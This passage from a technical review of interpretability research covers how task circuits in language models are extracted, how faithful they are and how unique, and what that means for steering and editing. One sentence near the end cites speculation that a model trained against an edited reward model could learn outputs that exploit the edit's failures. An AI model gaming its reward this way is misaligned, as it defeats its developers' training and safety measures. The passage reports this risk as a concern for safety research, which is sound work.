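The language model receives only the text, so it may group tokens that the model under study processes differently. In a second version, the researchers marked the tokens that most affected that model's output, based on each token's embedding and gradient. On the greater-than task, the version without marks put all four digits of the start year into one span, while the version with marks separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did.

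The main results use the best of three runs for each setting. In those runs, 92–100% of the divisions were valid, and people agreed with 82–100% of the individual spans. Single runs were less reliable, and one produced valid divisions for only 48% of prompts. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not meet the researchers' standard.

### Size and faithfulness

Haklay and colleagues tested IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, but tested the greater-than task only in GPT-2 small. Llama-3 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so the standard prompts do not work for it.

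Their third task, in Llama-3-8B, uses sentences from Winobias, a test for gender bias. In one example, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to complete a second sentence that says who "she" is. The right answer is "doctor", but on prompts of this kind the model chose the stereotyped profession, here "nurse", 65% of the time. The researchers kept only the prompts it got wrong, to find the parts of the model behind the biased answer. Different corrupted prompts would isolate different parts of the bias, so they replaced activations with averages over 16 prompts covering both pronouns and both stereotyped and counter-stereotyped cases.

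Their main measure was hard faithfulness, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token. In all four combinations of task and model, position-aware circuits reached high scores at much smaller sizes than circuits without positions. Schemas from the language model worked well, and adding the marks usually made them about as good as human schemas. In the main results for IOI in Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better than the human one, but across repeated runs there was no clear difference.

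Small Winobias circuits often gave the correct answer, even though the full model had given the biased answer on every prompt. The bias returned as the circuits grew, and the effect was stronger in position-aware circuits. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers. A small circuit can therefore include high-scoring edges for a behaviour and still produce the opposite.

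*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has since applied PEAP to language models that rate texts. Such a model may have to compare a premise with a hypothesis elsewhere in the prompt, so its circuit needs edges between positions.

### What a schema assumes

A schema requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, but the indirect object comes before the subject in ABBA prompts and after it in BABA prompts. Haklay and colleagues therefore treated them as two datasets, each with its own schema. They could have used one schema by putting both names into a single span, but this would have mixed the signals from two names that the model has to tell apart.

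Separating the name orders creates another risk, because the right answer is always in the same span in the ABBA dataset. A circuit could include the edge that copies the name from this span but omit the edges that detect the repeated name. When researchers test the circuit, the other names come from a corrupted prompt, so the circuit might favour "Mary" over "John" without doing the task. Nainani and colleagues found a related flaw in the original IOI circuit, whose fixed positions determined which name to discard. Even a small circuit with high faithfulness could have this problem. Testing the same role-labelled edges on BABA prompts would help, but researchers would first have to match the spans by role because the two schemas produce different abstract graphs.

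Prompts that share a schema may also use different circuits. The span for the first action can contain "went to the store" in one prompt and "had a long argument" in another, and averaging an edge's scores across the two prompts assumes that the edge has a similar role in both. Wu and colleagues found that the wording of a template can change the circuit, even when the task looks the same to people. Researchers could check the assumption by extracting a position-aware graph for each prompt and comparing the graphs within a schema before averaging the scores.

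## What variability implies for the claim that a circuit implements a behaviour

The sentence "this circuit implements IOI" can make at least five different claims, and differences between graphs are evidence against only some of them.

### Five claims in one sentence

| Claim | What it says about circuit C and task T | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average recovery | C reproduces the model's average performance on T | Faithfulness on new prompts |
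| Per-prompt recovery | C reproduces the model's behaviour on each prompt | The spread of the errors, including the largest |
| Uniqueness | No other subgraph of similar size does as well | A thorough search that finds no alternative |
| Specificity | C matters more to T than to other tasks | The effect of removing C on several tasks |
| One algorithm | C carries out one procedure that people can describe | Interventions whose results the procedure predicts |

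Most studies report faithfulness over a whole dataset, which supports only the claim that a circuit recovers the model's behaviour on average. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 on each of ten IOI prompts, and the empty circuit has 0. A proposed circuit has 3.5 on nine of the prompts and −1.5 on the tenth. Its average is (9 × 3.5 − 1.5) / 10 = 3.0, so its faithfulness over the dataset is 1, although it favours the wrong name on the tenth prompt. If a tenth of a larger dataset had that prompt's wording, a circuit could fail on all of those prompts and still have a faithfulness of 1.

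A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on every prompt of a task may still not be specific to that task. The full model, treated as its own circuit, reproduces its behaviour on every prompt of every task. Specificity needs a separate test, such as Li and Subramani's, which measured the gap between the effects of removing different tasks' circuits.

Most circuits in large models are probably not unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same task. The proof relies on the fact that different sets of numbers can have the same sum. If four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the right answer, the first and last add up to 5, and so do the middle two. A large model has far more combinations of edges, and their sums don't have to match exactly as long as the right answer still scores highest. The proof shows that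 such circuits exist, but not how often extraction methods find them.

Experiments also support this. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to test every candidate circuit and found several that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

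The claim that a behaviour comes from a single algorithm is the hardest to establish. In the small networks, one circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms passed a demanding test perfectly. In this test, researchers swap internal values between inputs and check whether the output changes as it should if the network used that algorithm. A model may also run more than one algorithm at once. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer in parallel.

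The best evidence for an algorithm therefore comes from prompts on which rival algorithms give different answers. On the repeated-name prompts for IOI, for example, the three-step algorithm gives no answer but GPT-2 small usually does, so the algorithm is a wrong or incomplete description of the model even though the same heads are involved.

### Worst cases for three published circuits

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests per-prompt recovery by looking for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. It measures the difference with the KL divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities for all possible next tokens and is zero if they are identical. If the full model is certain of "Mary", a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives "Mary" a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 means about 0.6%.

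For each task, they combined 1,000 original prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones to make a million pairs. The prompts in a pair could differ in details irrelevant to the task, such as the place and object in an IOI sentence. In a second test, they sampled a million pairs that matched in these details, as in the datasets used to find the circuits.

| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
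|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

When any pair was allowed, the IOI and Docstring circuits did badly even on average. The researchers defend this test by arguing that the published explanation of IOI mentions neither places nor objects, so changing them should not matter. But in this test the edges outside the circuit carry information from an unrelated sentence, which can make a circuit fail even if it contains every part of the mechanism. The matched pairs are a fairer test of whether the circuit does the task.

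On matched pairs, the IOI circuit is fairly close to the model on average, but the divergence exceeds 2.49 on one pair in a hundred. If the model were certain of the answer, the circuit would give that answer a probability of at most 8% on those pairs. In the prompt for one of the worst cases, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model's top prediction is "Stephen", while the circuit's is "Jacob".

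Many of the IOI failures involve a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Their lists of failures also fit other explanations. The ten worst matched prompts they list all have the same sentence frame, in which two people "had a lot of fun". In each of the ten worst unrestricted pairs, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names. The dataset has only eight objects, and four of those ten prompts are about a basketball.

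The Docstring failures have a clearer source. Seven of the ten worst unrestricted pairs used the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", although the word did not appear in the original prompt.

The greater-than circuit matched the model much more closely. Its worst unrestricted pairs combined a late start year, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in 01. Few endings are possible after 94 and almost all are possible after 01, so the replacement activations favour very different answers. Even so, the circuit and the model had the same top prediction in the ten worst cases. The worst matched prompts revealed a smaller omission, as the circuit seems to lack whatever makes the model prefer multiples of five. After the start year 1520, the model's top predictions were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21,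 23 and 22.

### Scores that explode because the model's effect is small

Miller and colleagues found single IOI prompts with faithfulness scores of tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues argue that most such extreme scores are harmless because they come from dividing by a very small number.

The denominator of faithfulness is the model's own effect, the change in its output between the corrupted prompt and the original. If a circuit's output differs from the model's by 0.2 and the model's effect is 0.5, the faithfulness error (the distance between faithfulness and 1) is 0.4. If the effect is only 0.01, the same difference gives an error of 20.

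Wu and colleagues first showed that averaging edge scores over prompts was not the main cause. When they extracted a separate circuit for each prompt from one agreement template, the errors still varied enormously. One prompt had an error of about 20, while most had low errors. On that prompt, the error was 0.27 with only 31 edges but rose to about 80 in a larger circuit. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence, and adding edges that belong to the mechanism can make the match worse.

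The researchers then compared the errors with the size of the model's effect. Prompts with very large errors usually had effects close to zero. When the gap between circuit and model was not divided by the model's effect, it was instead generally smaller on prompts with small effects. This held for most templates in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, although on greater-than they had to leave out the prompts with the largest effects.

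Division is only part of the explanation, however. On prompts with small effects, importance was spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of fixed size contained a smaller share of the total and missed proportionally more of what the model did. The loss was small in absolute terms, so it matters little for predicting the model's output, but it matters more for explaining a weak preference.

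The argument also does not apply to the adversarial evaluation, because KL divergence has no such denominator. When a circuit predicts "Jacob" and the model predicts "Stephen", the circuit has failed to reproduce the model's prediction, and the failure is not an artefact of the metric. An extreme faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence of a bad circuit, but a large gap between the circuit's output and the model's is strong evidence that the circuit does not recover the model's behaviour on that prompt.

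Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, which gives prompts with small effects little weight. But overshooting on some prompts can then cancel a shortfall on others, as in the ten-prompt example, where this method gives an error of 0. Adding up the absolute gaps instead gives 9 × 0.5 + 4.5 = 9, and dividing by the model's total effect of 30 gives an error of 0.30. This avoids both the tiny denominators and the cancellation.

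### Normalized Deviation Faithfulness

Wu and Barez propose a different remedy, a bounded score called Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF). For a prompt $q$ with corrupted version $q'$,

$$\mathrm{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

where $L$ is the measure of performance, $M$ is the full model and $C$ is the circuit. The score is 1 if the circuit matches the model exactly. It falls by the same amount whether the circuit does too well or too badly, and it cannot fall below 0.

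In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question about marketing, $L$ is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The full model scores 0.96, the corrupted run 0.53 and the circuit −0.13. The circuit's distance from the model is 0.96 + 0.13 = 1.09, and the model's effect is 0.96 − 0.53 = 0.43. Their ratio is 2.53, which the formula clips to 1, so the NDF is 0. Ordinary faithfulness is about −1.5.

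Clipping prevents one extreme score from dominating an average, but it also gives very different failures the same score. On another marketing question, the one where ordinary faithfulness was about 2.2, the circuit differs from the model by only 0.14, but the NDF is again 0 because the model's own effect is only 0.12. This circuit made a small error on a question where the model had hardly any preference, whereas the first circuit lost an answer the model was almost certain of.

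Clipping can also hide progress. If a better method raised the first circuit's score from −0.13 to 0.50, the distance would fall to 0.46, still more than 0.43, so the NDF would stay at 0. The NDF also keeps the small denominator that Wu and colleagues object to. A prompt with a tiny effect no longer gets a huge error, but it can still count as a complete failure. Reporting the three raw values next to the NDF would reveal such cases.

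### From different graphs to different mechanisms

When two prompts have different graphs, it is tempting to conclude that the model uses different mechanisms. This inference needs four premises:

1. The graphs differ by more than repeated extractions for the same kind of prompt would.
2. Each graph contains the parts that the model used on its prompt.
3. The parts that appear in only one graph affect the answer.
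4. Those parts do different work.

The first premise often fails when the differences are modest, because resampling the prompts can change much of a circuit. It holds best for the two groups of subject-verb agreement templates.

The second premise is doubtful whenever several subgraphs would suffice, because the method may return any of them. Wu and Barez found that only 30–50% of the edges in circuits for single IOI prompts were also in the circuit for the whole dataset. Some of the remaining edges may have been included by chance.

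A much larger experiment shows how much graphs can differ when the model stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) extracted IOI circuits from GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings. The settings all came from published implementations and included the scoring method, the ablation, the corrupted input and the measure of performance. A rule for choosing the circuit's size returned a circuit in 7,561 cases, and the median overlap between two of these circuits was 4%.

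Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the computation takes place, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The two most common statements placed it mainly in the early layers (41% of circuits) and mainly in the late layers (28%). Even among pairs of circuits of the same size, 27% differed in the layers named in their statements.

GPT-2 small's mechanism stayed the same when the settings changed, so nearly all the variation must come from the analysis. Different graphs therefore don't necessarily show different mechanisms. This matters most when researchers compare circuits from different studies. Analysing two prompts with identical settings avoids this problem.

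Mahale tested whether all these circuits are equivalent versions of one mechanism and found that their behaviour agreed hardly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But many of them may simply be poor circuits. About a third had only 10 edges, and over half were selected with comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, not whether the circuit works alone. If two subgraphs fail to reproduce the model, their disagreement may not be evidence about its mechanism.

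The third premise fails if the unshared edges were included only to fill the circuit's budget. Transfer tests check this directly, and circuits with many unshared edges often transferred in at least one direction.

The fourth premise can fail even when every edge matters, because different parts can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for common and rare tokens had different structures but carried out the same copying computation. To support the premise, researchers must show what the unshared parts contribute, for instance by swapping their outputs between prompts. This evidence is still largely missing for the agreement templates.

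### From shared parts to a shared mechanism

Inferring a shared mechanism from shared parts is no safer, because the shared parts may be ones that nearly every task uses. This is usually true of whole MLP blocks and sometimes true of attention heads.

Another assumption is that each shared part has the same function on both prompts. Inserting the heads' outputs from one prompt into another can establish this, as with the S-inhibition heads in IOI, but a list of shared heads cannot.

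Whether a part matters can also depend on how it is tested. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that zeroing neurons led to completely different conclusions from replacing the same neurons' activations with values from other inputs. Two studies could therefore disagree about which parts are shared even if they used the same models and prompts.

Finally, the inference assumes that the unshared parts do not change the procedure. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 99 of them, for an overlap of 0.98. If the edge that differs determines whether a head copies the first name or the second, the circuits will give opposite answers on every prompt. They still share most of their computation, so the conclusion depends on whether "the same mechanism" can include circuits that differ in this way.

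IOI and Colored Objects, for example, seem to share the final copying step, but their middle steps differ, so the algorithms as a whole are not the same.

### Steering and editing through a task circuit

Researchers also want to use circuits to control models. Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, and editing changes its weights. The goal determines which of the five claims has to be true.

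Disabling one circuit that can produce a behaviour may not remove the behaviour, because the model may have another route, such as the backup name movers in IOI. Having more than one possible circuit is therefore a much bigger problem for removing a behaviour than for explaining it.

A partial check is to ablate the circuit and test the rest of the model. Wu and Barez did this for their query circuits, and the remainder scored about as low as a random circuit. This suggests the model needed something in the circuit to answer normally. But the remainder scored equally low when they ablated the less faithful circuits from other methods. So the test can show that a circuit includes some necessary edges, but not that it includes the whole mechanism.

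Changing one effective route may be enough to strengthen or redirect a behaviour, so it matters less for this purpose whether that route is the only one. It matters more whether other tasks use parts of the route, because changing those parts can impair the other tasks.

There is some evidence that faithful circuits are better places to intervene. For each of 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the stereotyped pronoun, Wu and Barez compared the most faithful of ten circuits with the least faithful. They found gender-related features in each circuit and set them to zero. The average difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was initially 0.54. It fell by 0.063 when the features came from the most faithful circuits and by 0.011 when they came from the least faithful ones.

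The difference was statistically significant, but even the better intervention removed only about 12% of the bias. The test also used the same prompts as the circuit search, so it does not show that the effect would carry over to new wording.

In an example of failed transfer, Wu and colleagues tested circuits from two agreement prompts on each other's prompts, measuring the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. On a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent", the full model scored 0.12 and the prompt's own circuit 0.07. The circuit from the other prompt, about senators, scored −0.22, favouring the wrong form. In the other direction, the circuit from the teachers prompt scored 0.26 on the senators prompt, where the full model scored 0.35. A researcher who tested only this direction would have thought the circuits transferred reasonably well.

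Rare failures matter most when an optimisation process can find them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of editing a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. The model being trained might learn to produce the outputs on which the edit fails. They describe this as speculation, but it explains why good average performance may not be enough for safety.

An intervention can be useful even if the claim behind it is false. Someone who wants to reduce gender bias needs to know how much the intervention reduces it on new prompts and what else changes, and can measure both directly. Good results would not prove that the circuit is unique or that it implements a particular algorithm.

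### What to report with a circuit claim

The checks below distinguish the five claims. A circuit does not need to pass every check, since a researcher may want to make only one of the claims.

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| Average recovery | Faithfulness on new prompts, with the ablation, corrupted inputs, token positions, circuit size and order of averaging |
| Per-prompt recovery | Raw outputs of the model and circuit, high percentiles of the gap between them, results for each template and the worst prompts found |
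| Uniqueness | The overlap and faithfulness of circuits from new samples and other reasonable settings, and the model's performance with the circuit removed |
| Specificity | The damage to this task and others from removing the circuit, compared with control sets of the same size and type |
| One algorithm | Predictions made before an intervention, including for prompts on which a rival algorithm would give a different answer |
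| Use for steering or editing | Results on templates not used to find the circuit, in both directions of transfer, and effects on other tasks |

Estimating percentiles for per-prompt recovery takes relatively few prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on a percentile. With 59 prompts, the largest gap in the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as large as the true 95th percentile. With 1,282 prompts, a researcher can use the sample's 96th percentile instead, which gives a tighter limit with the same confidence.

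These limits apply only to the kinds of prompt in the sample. They also leave up to 5% of prompts with no limit on how much the circuit may differ from the model, so a claim about every prompt would need a proof or an exhaustive test.
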